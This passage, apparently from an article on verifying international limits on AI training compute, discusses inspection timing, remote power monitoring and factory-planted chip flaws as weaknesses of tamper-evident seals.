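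Timing is a bigger weakness. In the example of 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days. If inspectors arrived at unpredictable times, once every 90 days on average, the chance of a visit during the run would be about 28%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a visit every 12 or 13 days on average. A later visit could still find the broken seals, but by then the model would exist, and its weights can be copied. International nuclear inspectors, by contrast, may still have time to act after they find that uranium is missing, because it must first be built into a bomb.

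Remote monitoring could shorten the delay. Ansari thinks coarse monitoring of a data centre's power use could be deployed now. It could show that 100,000 chips declared idle were under heavy load, but not whether they were doing a forbidden training run or permitted commercial work. To tell these apart, inspectors would need a trustworthy count of the computation done on the chips. Nobody has yet built the meter to provide that count, so a seal that shows evidence of tampering is only part of the solution.

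The standard also works better against tampering after delivery than against a weakness planted in the factory. A chip that leaves the production line with a hidden flaw has an intact seal and a valid entry in the register. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check chips from design through manufacture, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends several layers of checks.
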